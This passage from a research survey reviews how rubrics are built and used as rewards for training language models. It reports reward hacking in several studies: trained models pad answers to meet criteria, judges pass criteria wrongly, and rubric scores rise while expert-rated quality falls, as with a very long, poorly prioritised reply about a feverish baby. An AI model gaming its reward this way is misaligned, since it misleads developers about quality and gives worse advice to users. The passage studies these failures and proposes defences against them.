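A criterion that every answer meets is no use for training, so Shen and colleagues developed RRD to split such criteria up. A model drafts a rubric from eight sample answers and breaks down any criterion that more than two of them meet. It then discards criteria that favour a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's, along with any that largely repeat another. It also gives less weight to criteria whose scores tend to rise and fall together, so that one quality doesn't count several times.

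RRD helped judges even before training. On JudgeBench, where the task is to pick the better of two answers, GPT-4o was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric. A rubric it wrote from the question alone lowered its accuracy to 42.9%, and RRD raised it to 73.3%.

When Shen and colleagues used the rubrics for training, the reward rose by up to 160% for Qwen3-4B and 60% for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 10% to 20% for earlier rubric methods. Those percentages are weak evidence of quality, because each run is scored on its own rubric, and a harder rubric leaves more room to improve. But the trained models also got the best results on two outside tests. On the harder part of HealthBench, Qwen3-4B gained 12.5 points for completeness but only 5.5 for accuracy.

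In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) draft five rubrics and keep the one that best separates a stronger model's answers from a weaker one's. They add criteria for anything the rubric misses, then remove criteria that favour the weaker model or that an evasive answer could meet. They measured how closely the resulting rankings of answers matched rankings from experts' rubrics. In the first round, the additions raised the average correlation from .364 to .395, and removing about four criteria per rubric raised it to .408. A second round raised it to .428, compared with .393 for RRD.

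They then trained Qwen3.5-9B with each method's rubrics and scored its answers to 500 new HealthBench questions against physicians' criteria. The model trained with Rubricon scored 4.5% higher than the one trained with RRD, and it still led when two other judges rescored the answers. But a correlation of .428 means that even the better rubrics often rank answers differently from the experts' rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the rubrics.

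In *RubricArmor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use one model to look for poor answers that would get full marks, and another to repair the rubric until such answers no longer would. Each repaired criterion must check one thing and not overlap with the others. The method picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, about 3 percentage points more than the best alternative, and produced the best trained model in 13 of 15 comparisons.

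Better rubrics don't always produce much better models. *From Structure to Validity* split criteria into a tree and tested them on sample answers before training Qwen3-4B. The model's HealthBench score rose from 38.1 to 38.9 when it reasoned before answering, and from 34.9 to 35.2 when it didn't.

Careless additions can also cancel out useful criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) describes a model that updated a rubric during training by copying two existing criteria and reversing their signs. An answer that earned a point under an original criterion then lost it under its copy, so the model could learn nothing from either.

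### When the score and the quality part ways

A rising training score can be misleading if the judge misapplies the criteria or if the criteria leave something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models then checked the judges' verdicts.

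At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly started to pass. With the weak judge, the share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The stronger judge therefore prevented most of these errors and kept their share from rising.

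Using a stronger judge did not fix the gaps in the rubric. When panel members compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a 7-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

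The rubrics may explain this pattern. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and under 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong or bloated. Adding pitfalls to the rubric may not be enough, since removing them in *Rubrics as Rewards* made no difference to the score. Mahmoud and colleagues note that their evidence is correlational.

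In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) followed the judge's errors over a longer run. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and every 20 steps they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same test answers. Both scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Harsher grading alone would explain lower scores throughout, but not scores that fell while the other judge's rose. Gao and colleagues had found the same rise and fall in 2023 with rewards learned from human preferences, so the problem isn't unique to rubrics.

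### How the sum changes what the model learns

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested whether the aggregation rule contributes to the decline. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness is the score on physicians' criteria kept out of training, such as whether the answer states clearly that the user needs emergency care. The same judge scored both, and it had not given the training rewards.

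| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate verdicts | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one judge rating the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, with conditions that void them | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When trained on the sum of the scores, the model gained about 5 points in coverage, but its appropriateness score fell by more than half. In response to the message "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that advice to seek care should not be buried in the text.

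Length was only part of the explanation. When the researchers halved the length limit, the answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness rose only to 27.1. Changing the aggregation rule while keeping the same criteria helped much more. When scores are summed, easy points can make up for a missed decision, which resembles the false credit that GEAR limits.

The weakness was visible before training. When the researchers deleted the most important recommendation from the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases, the summed reward fell by only 0.9 points. Rewording the answers without changing their meaning changed the reward by about as much.

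*From Structure to Validity* found little gain from changing the rule for combining the scores, but its judges graded existing answers. If most existing answers that do well on the easy criteria also get the main decision right, many rules will rank them similarly. Training can change this, because the model can improve on the easy criteria without getting better at the main decision.

None of the rules in the table restored the untrained model's appropriateness, though. Training the same model to imitate example answers, with no reward, raised its appropriateness to 66.3. Training on the summed scores lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing, where judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model.

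### Finding a failure and aiming at a target

Separate scores make these failures easier to diagnose. Mahmoud and colleagues collected more than 53,000 verdicts in which the training judge had wrongly passed a criterion, and had a model sort them by cause. In about a third, the criterion required two things and the judge had accepted just one as enough. Splitting such criteria into separate ones could fix this.

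But separate scores also give the model a fixed set of targets. The model usually doesn't see the rubric, but if a criterion earns the same points at every step, whatever else the answer contains, training will still strengthen any shortcut for meeting it. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step. In the later part of training, this raised Claude's average score on science from 50.4% to as much as 57.4%.

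Randomly dropping criteria works less well when the criteria overlap. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a group improved the results further. Even so, random dropping mostly slowed the decline. The science scores still fell 16 to 18 points from their peak, compared with 21.5 without it.

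Another approach is to revise the rubric as the model changes. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports gains from doing this, but in two comparisons, retraining a model from the start on the final rubric recovered only 5.0% and 20.7% of those gains. The criteria may work best when they match the mistakes the model is making at the time.

Going back to one overall rating would not remove the problem. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), which trained models to show clothes on pictures of people, the rubric reward rose and then collapsed. A direct overall rating also peaked early, then drifted below its starting point. Only a reward based on counting errors kept improving. Counting errors makes it harder to gain points by adding more, but the judge has to be able to find them.

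Developers can catch the decline by keeping some criteria, or a stronger judge, out of the training. Claude cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so the researchers could afford it only for periodic checks, but these were enough to show when quality peaked. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers while it can see the rubric, and the developer measures how likely the model would be to write the same answers without the rubric. In training with the weak judge, this measure stopped improving within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the training judge's scores were still rising. Developers can use the measure to decide when to stop training, but not to find problems that the rubric doesn't cover.
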